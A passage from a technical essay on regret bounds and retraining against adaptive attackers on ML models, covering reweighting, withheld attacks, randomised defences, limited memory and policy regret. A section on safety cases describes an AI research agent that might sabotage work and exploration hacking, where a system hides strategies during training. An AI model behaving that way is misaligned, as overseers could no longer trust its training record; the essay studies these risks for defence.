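2. The defender trains a new model on the weighted mix. The training need not be perfect, but the weighted loss must be at most α times the lowest achievable.

After T repetitions the defender keeps all T models and draws one of them uniformly at random. Let τ be the worst-case loss of the best single model, and let every loss lie between 0 and 1. With a suitable η, the expected loss of the random model on each of the m functions is at most

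ατ + √(2 ln m / T).

The proof follows the derivation above with the sides exchanged. Because the attacker has low regret, the average weighted loss is at least the highest average of any single loss function, minus √(2 ln m / T). In every repetition, the defender's weighted loss is at most α times the weighted loss of the best single model. That model's loss is at most τ on each function, and therefore at most τ on any weighted mix, so the average weighted loss is at most ατ. Combining the lower and upper bounds gives the theorem. The proof uses the assumption about α in place of convexity in the parameters.

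An appendix strengthens the result by replacing τ with the minimax value for mixtures. In the blurring game, this value is 0.86, while τ is 0.90. Reweighting also fixes the failure of Li and colleagues' retraining loop, which stopped at a model with worst-case loss 1 in the straight-line example. With exact training, reweighting the two extreme attacks in that example yields a mixture whose worst-case expected loss approaches 0.5.

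The number of models the defender must train grows slowly with the number of attacks and quickly with the required accuracy. Reducing the second term to 0.1 takes about 280 models for 4 attacks and about 2,800 for a million. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 times as many in both cases. The factor α is a bigger problem. If τ is 0.5, the guarantee is vacuous when α is 2, and nobody can measure α for a neural network without knowing the lowest achievable loss.

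For many prediction tasks, the defender can avoid the random draw by averaging the models' predictions. The loss must be convex in the prediction but need not be convex in the parameters, and the usual losses for training classifiers meet this condition. Chen, Lucier and colleagues point out that for networks, the averaged model amounts to one larger network with an extra layer on top.

Finding one model from the original set, however, can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless a large class of problems believed to be intractable can also be solved efficiently. The problem is hard even when the losses are linear and the defender can train perfectly on any weighted mix. The proof uses set packing, the problem of finding k sets in a collection that share no members, and treats each choice of k items as a model.

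Some items represent the sets, and the rest are decoys. Each loss function has its own k decoys, which together add a loss of 1 to that function and nothing to the others. The defender can therefore train easily on a weighted mix by picking the decoys of whichever function has the least weight. Drawing one of the m groups of decoys at random also works well, giving an expected loss of 1/m on every function. But a single good model must avoid the decoys. Its worst-case loss can be below 3/m if k disjoint sets exist and is at least 4/m if they do not, so finding a nearly optimal model would solve the packing problem. The theorem states that finding a model within k/m of the optimum is hard, but the proof establishes this only for models within 1/m.

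The experiments were small, even for 2017. Chen, Lucier and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on 55,000 handwritten digits. They made four sets of images, each with four versions of every handwritten digit (the original and three alterations), and did ten runs of 50 repetitions each. The table gives the average loss on whichever version was worst. A network that assigned a probability of 10% to each of the ten digits would have a loss of about 2.30.

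| Method | Backgrounds | Shrinking | Pixel changes | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one version (best of four) | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Training on an equal mix | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Reweighting, one network drawn at random | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Reweighting, averaged predictions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Reweighting helped a lot with backgrounds but hardly at all with pixel changes, where an equal mix was already close to the best choice. Averaging the predictions lowered the loss much further than the theory requires. The weights also settled at nearly the same values in every run, with no sign of lasting cycles. The theorem doesn't explain these results. The loss in the experiment can exceed 1, and even on a scale from 0 to 1 the second term would be 0.24 for four versions and 50 repetitions. The alterations also didn't adapt to the network,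 whereas a best-responding attacker's alterations would.

### Attacks held in reserve

A defender can have low regret and the worst possible robustness if the attacker doesn't use its best attack. Suppose model C has a loss of 0 on smudged images and 1 on images containing a certain hidden pattern, while model D has a loss of 0 on both. If the defender deploys C and the attacker sends smudged images in every round, every loss is 0 and so is the regret. The recorded losses give the defender no reason to replace C. But C's worst-case loss is 1, and the defender could have deployed D, whose worst-case loss is 0.

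The derivation breaks at step 1, because the recorded loss is now below the worst-case loss. Let s_t = r(θ_t) − ℓ(θ_t, a_t) be the damage that the attacker left undone in round t. The corrected inequality is

(1/T) Σ r(θ_t) ≤ min over θ of r(θ) + R_T / T + (1/T) Σ s_t.

In the example, s_t is 1 in every round. Nobody can calculate s_t from the record of attacks, because that requires r(θ_t), the quantity the defender wanted to find. The defender's own search for attacks gives only a lower bound on r(θ_t), because it can miss the worst attack.

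Using an attack reveals it, and the defender then retrains, so an attacker with one good attack will save it for the round in which success is worth most. An attacker may also be incompetent for a long time and then improve, which produces the same record. Once the hidden pattern appears, a defender who refits to all past attacks switches to D immediately and ends with a total regret of 1, or 0.0001 per round over 10,000 rounds.

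### When every model is weak

The inequality compares the defender with the most robust model available, which may not be robust at all. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example. Half of the data points are at 0 and have label −1. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1.

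One classifier gives the label +1 to everything left of −1/2, and the other to everything right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack. The lowest worst-case loss a defender can get by choosing one of the two is therefore 1, so the inequality holds however the defender behaves and guarantees nothing. Drawing one of the two at random for each prediction reduces the worst-case expected loss to 3/4, because an attacker who moves a point away from 0 has to guess which classifier will be used.

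Meunier and colleagues also proved that, once both sides may randomise, the value of such a game is the same whichever side commits first. The minimax value for mixtures is therefore the right benchmark here, but it can still be high. In this example, adding a classifier that always answers −1 helps a little, because it is wrong half the time whatever the attacker does. No classifier can do better, since the attacker can move every point to 0, where the two labels can't be told apart. A defender with zero regret against all possible classifiers would still be wrong half the time, and the most robust option would be a model that has learned nothing. Retraining can't reduce this error. Only better inputs or tighter limits on what the attacker may do can.

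### Average loss and catastrophic failure

Low average regret may be the wrong goal even with a perfect comparator and an attacker who attacks at full strength. If one of 1,000 models never fails and each complete failure counts as a loss of 1, the Hedge bound for 10,000 rounds still allows up to 186 expected failures. That may be tolerable for a spam filter, but not for a system where any one failure could be disastrous. The bound also assumes that the defender survives each failure and can retrain.

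Giving severe failures a higher loss doesn't solve the problem, because losses must lie between 0 and 1. If a disaster has a loss of 1 and an ordinary failure has a loss of 0.001, then an ordinary failure in every one of the 10,000 rounds adds up to a loss of 10. A bound of 186 therefore doesn't limit ordinary failures at all, and it still allows 186 disasters.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend), has built much of his work around this distinction. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He measures a learning system by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs, so no amount of ordinary success can make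 up for a catastrophe.

Christiano proposes running the attacks before deployment, when failures are harmless. Before each real episode, an adversary tries to make the system fail catastrophically. If the adversary succeeds, the system trains on the failure and the testing starts again. The system goes into use only after the adversary has failed N times in a row. Christiano would ideally search every possible situation, but that takes exponential time, and he doubts that the adversary alone is enough.

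A rough calculation supports the doubt. Suppose the tests are independent and no easier than real use, and the defender wants at most a 5% chance of any catastrophe in 10,000 rounds. The chance per round must then be about 5 in a million. The defender needs about 600,000 tests without a failure to establish that for one fixed model with 95% confidence. A reader of Christiano's post raised another difficulty. The proposal assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, which is false if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can produce a bad outcome by itself.

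Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, isolates the part of the problem that regret can handle. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. He sets a formal target using ρ, the most that one decision can change the total value achieved, and k, the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. The system should end up within order

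ρk√T

of what an aligned system would have achieved over T decisions. For T = 10,000 and k = 10 this is 1,000ρ, leaving out constants. If one decision can cost at most a millionth of everything at stake, the shortfall is 0.1% of the total. If one decision can cost everything, the bound is 1,000 times what there is to lose.

Christiano takes the square root from the regret bound for gradient descent on convex losses. He concedes that such a bound is hard to prove for neural networks but expects something similar to hold in practice. The setting also requires that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training. He warns that low stakes in each decision don't make a situation safe, because things can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that no human understands. The distinction has also influenced practical research. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*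 (2022), an interview about an adversarial training project, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into the problems of overseeing a system and avoiding catastrophes.

The idea has since appeared in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, presents one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent itself might sabotage the research. The developer trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner, and continues this training during use. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the developer resets everything.

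Buhl and colleagues give the total shortfall as order ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remains after successful training. The second term grows in proportion to T, so it eventually exceeds the first. With k = 1 and ε′ = 1%, both terms equal 100ρ after 10,000 decisions, but after a million decisions the regret term is 1,000ρ and the error term is 10,000ρ. More retraining can't remove mistakes that the training signal doesn't detect.

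To argue from a low average to safety, the sketch adds the claim that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one run, more than the system's error rate allows. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and Z is 50. The average run then contains 10 bad actions, fewer than Z. But the average would be the same if every fifth run contained 50 bad actions and the others contained none, so the argument needs a limit on bad actions in each run. It also requires that runs cannot coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the datacentre.

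The withheld attack corresponds here to exploration hacking, in which a system could avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never rewards or corrects them. Its record would then look better than its abilities warrant. Buhl and colleagues require evidence against this and say that nobody yet knows how to obtain it robustly. They also accept that the argument fails where a few errors can do great harm, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used in such settings. Among other things, they suggest applying the same training pressure to several candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, so that errors can be corrected before they cause damage. They do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

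## What the attacker has seen when it attacks

The bound on worst-case loss assumes an attacker who finds the most damaging attack in every round. The attacker must therefore know which model the defender has deployed, or at least the probabilities the defender uses to choose it. Many attackers know less. For example, a spammer may have tested messages only on last month's filter.

A game with two models and two attacks shows how much this matters. Attack 1 causes a loss of 1 on model 1 and no loss on model 2, and attack 2 does the reverse. Each model therefore has a worst-case loss of 1, while a mixture that draws each model half the time has a worst-case expected loss of 1/2. No mixture does better, so 1/2 is the minimax value for mixtures.

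### Four kinds of attacker

Suppose that every attacker knows the defender's retraining rule. They differ in what else they have seen:

1. An oblivious attacker has seen nothing and fixes the whole sequence of attacks in advance.
2. A second attacker has seen the models that the defender deployed in earlier rounds.
3. A third also sees the current mixture, meaning the probabilities for the coming draw.
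4. An anticipatory attacker sees which model the defender has drawn.

The table gives the expected total loss that each attacker can force on the best possible defender in the two-model game. The last column lists the rules whose regret bounds still hold. It includes gradient descent only for convex losses.

| What the attacker has seen | Loss over T rounds | Rules whose regret bounds hold |
|---|---|---|
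| Nothing | T/2 | Hedge, perturbed leader, gradient descent |
| Earlier models | T/2 | The same, with a fresh random draw each round |
| The current mixture | T/2 | The same, with a fresh random draw each round |
| The current draw | T | Gradient descent |

Even the oblivious attacker can force T/2 expected failures by tossing a coin in advance for each round, because whatever the defender deploys then fails with probability 1/2. A defender who also tosses a coin each round limits the first three attackers to the same T/2, so an attacker gains nothing by seeing this mixture.

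Always tossing a fair coin is not a no-regret rule, though. If the attacker uses attack 1 in every round, the coin-tossing defender loses T/2 while model 2 loses nothing. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected loss is at most 59 above that of the better model, so it is at most 59 against an attacker who only uses attack 1 and at most 5,059 against any of the first three attackers. The proof of Hedge's bound works one round at a time and allows the attack to depend on the current probabilities. Unlucky draws can push the actual loss above the expected loss, but *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) gives a version of the bound that holds with high probability. In this game, the actual loss stays within about 152 of the expected loss with 99% probability.

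The first two attackers differ when the defender reuses its randomness. Suppose the defender tosses one coin at the start and keeps the chosen model for all T rounds. Its expected loss is still T/2 against attacks fixed in advance, but an attacker who sees the model after round 1 breaks it in every later round, which raises the expected loss to T − 1/2. For the same reason, follow the perturbed leader needs fresh noise in each round when the attacker can see past models.

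The second and third attackers differ only if the defender keeps something private. Hedge computes its probabilities from the recorded attacks, so anyone who has the record and knows the rule can compute them too. A defender does have private information if it selects a few models to track and keeps the selection secret.

An anticipatory attacker sees the draw before it attacks, so it breaks the drawn model every time. The defender loses T, while the better of the two models loses at most T/2, so regret is at least T/2 under any rule. The same bound holds for the deterministic player in Hazan's two-option example, because an attacker can work out that player's choices beforehand.

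### An attacker one version behind

Attacks take time to build, and a lagged attacker uses one built against an earlier model. Suppose the attack in round t is the worst possible attack on θ_{t−1}, and the defender alternates between models 1 and 2. From round 2 onwards, every attack targets the model the defender has just withdrawn, so the defender incurs no loss, even though both models have a worst-case loss of 1.

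The recorded attacks alternate, so either model would have lost about T/2 against them, and the defender's regret is about −T/2. This comparison holds the attacks fixed, but the same attacker would have broken a model that stayed in place. Policy regret takes this into account.

The protection is also fragile. An attacker two versions behind breaks every model from round 3 onwards, because the defender is again using the model from two rounds ago. Older information is more useful to the attacker here than newer information. An attacker who notices the pattern does just as well.

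Slow updates restore the link between recorded losses and robustness. Suppose that moving the model by one unit never changes the loss on any attack by more than G. Then

ℓ(θ_{t−1}, a_t) ≤ ℓ(θ_t, a_t) + G‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖.

The left side equals r(θ_{t−1}), because a_t is the worst attack on that model. If the model has barely moved, a strong attack on the old version is nearly as strong against the new one, and the damage shows up in the record. Summing over rounds gives

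Σ r(θ_{t−1}) ≤ Σ ℓ(θ_t, a_t) + G Σ ‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖,

with each sum running from t = 2 to T.

Online gradient descent moves the model by at most ηG per round, so the last term is at most ηG²T. With the usual step size η = D/(G√T), that is GD√T, the same size as the regret bound. For convex losses, the argument from regret to worst-case loss then gives

(1/T) Σ r(θ_t) ≤ min over θ of r(θ) + 2GD/√T + 1/T.

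The final 1/T allows for the last model, which no recorded attack targeted.

In the two-model game, let θ be the probability of drawing model 2, and let the attacker see the previous round's mixture. The expected losses under the two attacks are 1 − θ and θ, so G = D = 1. After 10,000 rounds, the average worst-case expected loss is at most 0.5201, close to the minimum of 0.5. The inequality also holds for the alternating defender, which moves a distance of 1 every round, but in that case it is just 1 ≤ 0 + 1.

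A longer lag weakens the bound gradually. If the attacker is k versions behind, the correction is k times as large, and the two terms add up to (k + 1)GD√T. Reducing the step size to D/(G√((2k + 1)T)) lowers the total to GD√((2k + 1)T). For a lag of ten rounds, the factor in front of GD√T falls from 11 to about 4.6.

Against the attacker one version behind, the slow defender loses about half the time, while the alternating defender loses nothing. With a step size of 0.01, the slow defender also needs 100 rounds of the same attack to shift entirely from one model to the other. But it can tell from the record how vulnerable its current model is. A defender that could be certain attackers would always stay exactly one version behind should keep switching, but it is hard to see how it could be certain of that.

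### Anticipatory attackers and strong learners

Pokutta and Xu classify attackers by whether the attack a_t in round t can depend on ξ_t, the random number behind the defender's draw in that round. An attack sequence is anticipatory if a_t may depend on ξ_1, …, ξ_t, and non-anticipatory if it may depend only on ξ_1, …, ξ_{t−1}. The first three attackers in the table are non-anticipatory, and so is the "adaptive adversary" of the online learning literature. A regret bound against adaptive adversaries therefore does not automatically cover an attacker who tests attacks on the drawn model.

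A rule is called a weak learner if its regret bound holds, with high probability, against every non-anticipatory sequence, and a strong learner if the bound also holds against anticipatory sequences. Online gradient descent is a strong learner because it uses no randomness, whereas follow the perturbed leader is only a weak one.

Hedge is a weak learner when it draws one model at random according to its weights. Another version uses the same weights to average the models' predictions, and it is a strong learner because it is deterministic. The usual proof for the random version shows that its expected loss matches a bound for the weighted average, and this step fails if the attacker has seen the draw.

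Suppose each model in the two-model game outputs the probability that a message is spam, the defender averages the two outputs, and the loss is the average's distance from the truth. On a spam message altered by attack 1, model 1 outputs 0 and model 2 outputs 1, so the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. There is no draw for the attacker to see. But a real filter must either deliver the message or block it, and the guarantee for the averaged prediction does not carry over to that decision.

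In the two-model game, no rule can be a strong learner unless the defender can blend models. Gradient descent is exempt from this result only because its convexity assumptions let the defender deploy a blend.

### A counterexample from robust optimisation

Overlooking the current draw has caused an error in published work. Robust optimisation looks for a decision that does well whatever the uncertain data turns out to be. One family of methods solves such problems by simulating a game. In each round, a learning rule picks the data and the decision-maker picks the best decision for it. The methods then return the average of all the decisions. The decision-maker has the defender's role and the data has the attacker's, but here the attacker's side randomises and the defender's side sees the result.

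Ben-Tal, Hazan and colleagues proposed two methods of this kind in 2015. The first uses online convex optimisation to choose the data, and the second uses follow the perturbed leader. Pokutta and Xu give a counterexample to the theorem for the second method. In terms of payoffs, where more is better, it has three extreme states of the data and three basic decisions, here called P, Q and O:

| State of the data | Payoff of P | Payoff of Q | Payoff of O |
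|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | 0 |

The decision-maker may also blend the decisions, which blends their payoffs in the same proportions. Decision O guarantees a payoff of 0. No decision or blend guarantees more, because its payoffs in states 1 and 2 are always equal and opposite.

Follow the perturbed leader always picks one of the three extreme states. The decision-maker responds to states 1 and 3 with P and to state 2 with Q, so the averaged decision contains only P and Q. If Q makes up a share s of it, the payoffs in the three states are 1 − 4s, 4s − 1 and 1 − 6s. The smallest of these is at most −1/5, which it reaches at s = 1/5. However long the method runs, it therefore returns a decision that guarantees at most −1/5, although a decision guaranteeing 0 was available. The decision-maker earns at least 1 in every round, so according to the 2015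 theorem the averaged decision should earn nearly 1 in every state, with a shortfall of order 1/√T.

The regret bound for the perturbed leader doesn't apply here, because the decision-maker has seen the draw. If the decision-maker knew only the odds, O could be the best response. With a 55% chance of state 2 and a 45% chance of state 3, for example, P has an expected payoff of −0.1 and Q of −0.6, while O still earns 0.

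Pokutta and Xu show that the first method from 2015 works on this example. It moves the data gradually through blends of the states, without random sampling. They also conclude that the reweighting method of Chen, Lucier and colleagues is sound. In that method, the defender trains on the whole weighted mix of losses rather than on a single sampled loss.

Randomised rules become safe again if both sides choose at the same time. Pokutta and Xu prove that the defender's averaged decision then has a worst-case loss within (R_x + R_u)/T of the minimum, where R_x and R_u are the two sides' regrets. The loss must be convex in the decision but can have any shape in the data. If the loss isn't convex, the defender can keep all its decisions as a mixture, and the same bound holds relative to the minimax value for mixtures. If both sides use Hedge for 10,000 rounds in the two-model game, the mixture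 given by the defender's average probabilities has a worst-case expected loss of at most 0.512. But the defender runs this computation privately before deployment, and a real attacker need not choose at the same time.

### What a mixture can achieve

In the two-model game, the attacker gains nothing from seeing the defender's best mixture. The same holds for classifiers in general, because Meunier and colleagues proved that the value of the game does not depend on which side commits first. Seeing the mixture therefore helps the attacker only when the defender has chosen a worse one.

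The theorem requires the loss to be bounded and to satisfy a continuity condition in the input. It covers ordinary classification errors for networks with continuous activation functions. An exactly optimal mixture may not exist without further conditions on the set of models, but the defender can always get arbitrarily close to optimal.

The attacker also has to randomise to reach this equilibrium. In Meunier and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the even mixture of two classifiers is wrong 3/4 of the time under attack. If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to the right, a defender who knew this could pick a single classifier and be wrong only half the time. Choosing the direction by coin toss removes that option. But randomising does not strengthen an attack on a known mixture, because some fixed choice of altered inputs always does equal damage.

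To find a good mixture of L given models, Meunier and colleagues repeatedly compute the worst attack on the current mixture, then take a small gradient step in the models' probabilities. With exact attacks and losses between 0 and 1, the best mixture found in T steps is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum. For two models, this bound is 0.1 after 800 steps. The guarantee depends on finding the worst attack, which is usually NP-hard.

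For neural networks, Meunier and colleagues trained the models and the probabilities together, without a guarantee. They used between one and four networks on CIFAR-10 and adapted their attacks to target the mixture as a whole. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point against these attacks, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result was the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues say it is hard to draw precise conclusions.

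Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, tried to close the gap between this practice and the theory. Earlier methods with guarantees required a fixed list of models, restricted the kinds of mixture, or stored every past strategy. Their method, FRAT, keeps a small set of networks and updates it in three ways:

- Each network takes a gradient step on the current attacks.
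- Networks with lower losses gain weight, as in Hedge.
- The attacker samples new attacks at random, favouring those that do the most damage to the average of the defender's past mixtures.

The third step is a noisy form of fictitious play. Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to an equilibrium at a rate of order 1/T, where T is the running time. That version runs in continuous time and can spread its probability over all possible networks. The practical algorithm takes discrete steps with a fixed number of networks, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

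### Fresh draws and repeated tries

A deployed model usually answers many queries in each round, so a defender with a mixture must decide how often to draw from it. Suppose the defender draws one model per round, and the attacker can send 100 queries and see which attacks succeed. In the two-model game, sending attack 1 first reveals which model was drawn, because it works only against model 1. The attacker can then use the attack that works for the remaining queries, so an expected 99.5 of the 100 attacks succeed. Drawing a fresh model for every query reduces this to 50, provided the attacker cannot see the draw. A user who runs the system on their own computer may be able to see it.

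Fresh draws have a weakness of their own. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, all of k independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.5, the attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries. The average loss is still 0.5, so regret, which is computed from average losses, is no worse. The average is the wrong measure if the attacker needs only one success. To keep the chance of any success in 100 tries below 5%, the defender needs p to be no more than about 0.05%.

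Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, conclude that defenders should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker knows how the defence works. They argue that a randomised defence can be less secure in deployment than its deterministic counterpart. They also present evidence that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate and that removing the randomness doesn't weaken a truly robust defence.

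Repeated tries are the strongest argument for this view when p is small. Suppose an altered image fools 5% of the models in a large mixture. If the defender draws a model at random for each query, the attacker can resubmit the image and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 59 tries. If all the models vote instead, the image fails every time, and the attacker would have to find another image that fools more than half of them.

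In the two-model game, randomising helps the defender. An attacker needs at most two tries to break a fixed model, but has only a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries if the model is redrawn each time. Randomising is useful when every model has a serious weakness and each successful attack does limited damage, but voting is better when most models already resist an attack. Defenders can also limit the number of tries, for instance by blocking accounts that submit many near-identical inputs.

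### Defenders with little storage

The attacker's knowledge also affects how much the defender has to remember. Hedge stores a running total of the losses of each of its n models. Peng and Zhang found that a defender can manage with much less if the attacker fixes the attacks in advance. Their basic rule divides time into blocks and keeps a small pool of models:

1. At the start of each block, add a few randomly chosen models to the pool.
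2. Run Hedge on the pool during the block.
3. At the end, remove any model that an older member of the pool has beaten or nearly matched since the newer one joined.

The best model may never stay in the pool for long, but whenever the rule removes it, some older member has done almost as well. In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) reduced the method's regret to order √(nT/S) with S units of storage, ignoring logarithmic factors. No rule can do substantially better. With a million models and room for 1,000, the regret is about 0.1 per round after 100,000 rounds, again ignoring those factors.

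An attacker who can see the earlier models can break the ones the defender has recently used and leave the rest alone. The few models the defender tracks then keep coming under attack, while a model it has forgotten may have low losses. Peng and Rubinstein proved that, for n models, the defender needs storage of order √n against this attacker, up to logarithmic factors, for its regret to grow more slowly than T, and they gave a rule that succeeds with about that much. If the attacker sees the current mixture, the requirement rises to order n, which is what Hedge uses. For a million models, that means roughly 1,000 units of storage in the first case and a million in the second.

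Peng and Zhang's proof for an attacker who sees the mixture uses a larger version of the two-model game with decoys added. Out of n models, k form a secret set, and the rest are decoys that always have a loss of 4. Each attack causes a loss of 1 on at most one model in the set and doesn't affect the others in it.

1. The best mixture spreads its probability evenly over the secret set and loses 1/k. A defender whose regret is at most 1/(2k) per round must therefore average at most 3/(2k), even against an attacker who always finds the worst attack on the current mixture.
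2. A defender with M bits of storage has at most 2^M possible states, and so at most 2^M mixtures to choose from.
3. A mixture that loses less than 2/k must give at least k/4 models a probability of 1/(2k) or more, and all of these must belong to the secret set. Once the mixture has fixed those models, at most 3k/4 members of the set are still free to vary.
4. If M is (k/5) log₂ n, there are n^{k/5} states, and together their mixtures suit only a small fraction of the possible secret sets. For a typical set, the defender's expected loss is at least 1.9/k in every round, which contradicts step 1.

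The threshold in step 4 is low, at about 200 bits for a million models and k = 50. Peng and Rubinstein state that their technique raises the requirement to order n for any rule whose regret grows more slowly than T.

A modern computer can easily store a million running totals, so the result matters only for very large sets of models. A model with just 100 on-off settings has 2^100 possible versions. Even √n is then about 10^15, which is too many totals for most defenders to store. A defender can instead archive the attacks and refit to them, since the archive grows with the number of rounds, not with the number of models. A defender can also use the structure of the problem, as online gradient descent does. It stores only the current model, yet for convex losses its bound holds against all four attackers. Peng and Rubinstein leave open how far other kinds of structure can reduce the storage.

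## Attackers whose behaviour depends on the defender's past choices

Ordinary regret holds the recorded attacks fixed, even though a different defence would have drawn different attacks. In the blurring game, this only made the defender look slightly worse than it was. With other attackers, regret can be low even when the defender's own choices made every later attack more damaging.

### Two definitions of regret

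After the defender has deployed models θ_1 to θ_t, the loss in round t is f_t(θ_1, …, θ_t). This function includes the attacker's reactions, so changing an early model can change a much later loss. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the two measures as follows, taking expectations if the defender randomises.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
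| Ordinary regret | Σ f_t(θ_1, …, θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ_1, …, θ_{t−1}, θ) |
| Policy regret | Σ f_t(θ_1, …, θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ, …, θ) |

Ordinary regret replaces the model in one round at a time and leaves the earlier rounds unchanged. The attacker therefore reacts to the models the defender deployed, even though the comparator is supposed to have replaced them, which could never happen. Policy regret assumes that the defender uses the comparator from round 1 and that the attacker reacts to it throughout. If the attacker picks a_t without seeing the current model, ordinary regret in the table equals R_T.

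Arora and colleagues point out that a defender can lower its ordinary regret either by losing less or by making the comparators lose more. Suppose that deploying a certain model always provokes an attack in the next round that breaks every model. A defender who keeps deploying it loses 1 in every round after the first, but so does every comparator, so ordinary regret never exceeds 1.

### Why no rule always works

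No retraining rule can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive attacker. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the first model decides everything:

1. The attacker knows the defender's rule and finds a model y that the defender deploys first with some probability p above zero.
2. Round 1 costs the defender nothing.
3. In every later round the loss is 1 if the first model was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the defender has deployed since.

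The defender's expected loss is p(T − 1). Keeping any other model throughout would have given zero loss, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. Ordinary regret is zero because all models have the same loss in every round.

Randomising the first choice doesn't help much. With N models, at least one has a probability of at most 1/N of being deployed first. If the attacker spares the defender only when the defender started with that model, the expected loss is at least (1 − 1/N)(T − 1), whereas deploying that model in every round would have led to no loss.

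Suppose a developer must decide in round 1 whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, or to offer the model only as an online service. The developer cannot undo publication, because people keep copies. Suppose also that attackers who study a copy find attacks that break every later model, and that they would have found none without it. After publication the developer loses 1 in each remaining round. No later model would have done better against those attacks, so ordinary regret is zero, but over 1,000 rounds policy regret is 999. Real cases are less extreme, since attacks on one network only sometimes work on another and attackers also break models whose weights are private. In this example, no retraining rule could help the developer, because it made the only choice that mattered before it had anything to learn from.

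The damage can build up over many rounds rather than come from a single mistake. EXP3 is a relative of Hedge for a defender who sees only the loss of the model it deployed. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker who runs a copy of EXP3 and gives each model a loss equal to the probability the copy currently assigns it, so the models the defender relies on most do worst. The probabilities converge to equal shares, and with N models the defender keeps losing about 1/N per round. If the defender had kept a single model, the copy would have shifted probability to the other models, and the loss per round would have fallen towards zero.

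### Holding each model for a block of rounds

The attacker in the impossibility proof never forgets round 1. An attacker has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current model and the m models before it. Against such attackers, Arora and colleagues turn any no-regret rule into one with low policy regret. The defender divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and keeps one model for the whole of each block. At the end of the block, it gives the rule the average loss, and the rule picks the next model. If the rule's ordinary regret over J choices is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

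τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The three terms come from the following steps:

1. The rule treats each block as one round, so its regret in block averages is at most R(T/τ). Multiplying by τ converts this into rounds.
2. That regret uses a comparator that takes over at the start of a block. For the first m rounds of the block, the attacker still remembers earlier models, so the comparator's loss may differ from what it would have been after a whole game with that model. The difference is at most m per block, or mT/τ in total.
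3. For the rest of the block the attacker remembers only the comparator, and the two losses are equal.
4. An incomplete block at the end costs at most τ.

The defender can't use Hedge for this by replaying recorded attacks. A replay shows how another model would have performed against the attacks that the deployed model prompted, but not which attacks the other model would have prompted. The defender therefore knows only the loss of the model it deployed, and EXP3 is designed for that case. With N models, EXP3 has R(J) = √(7JN ln N).

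For any rule with R(J) = C√J, the bound becomes C√(Tτ) + mT/τ + τ. Longer blocks raise the first term, because the rule gets fewer lessons, and lower the second, because the attacker adjusts to a new model less often. Leaving out the small last term, the best block length is

τ = (2m/C)^(2/3) T^(1/3),

and the bound is then about 1.9(mC²)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Regret of order √T has become policy regret of order T^(2/3). A defender who doesn't know m can use τ = C^(−2/3) T^(1/3) instead. The bound still grows like T^(2/3), but it is proportional to m + 1 rather than to the cube root of m.

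The table applies the bound to two models, an attacker with a memory of 10 rounds, and a million rounds.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Regret of the rule, per round | Cost of the attacker's memory, per round | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| 345 | 2,900 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
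| 10,000 | 100 | 0.312 | 0.001 | 0.313 |

This means retraining rarely enough that each model stays in use for much longer than attackers take to react to it. Otherwise the defender mostly measures attackers' reactions to the previous model. Blocks that are somewhat too long also add less regret than blocks that are too short by the same factor.

Against an attacker without memory, the defender should update every round rather than once per block. The block rule also leaves a failing model in service until the block ends, the opposite of OpenAI's rapid response loop. A million rounds is realistic only if each attack counts as a round. After 10,000 rounds, the best block length still allows a policy regret of about 0.4 per round.

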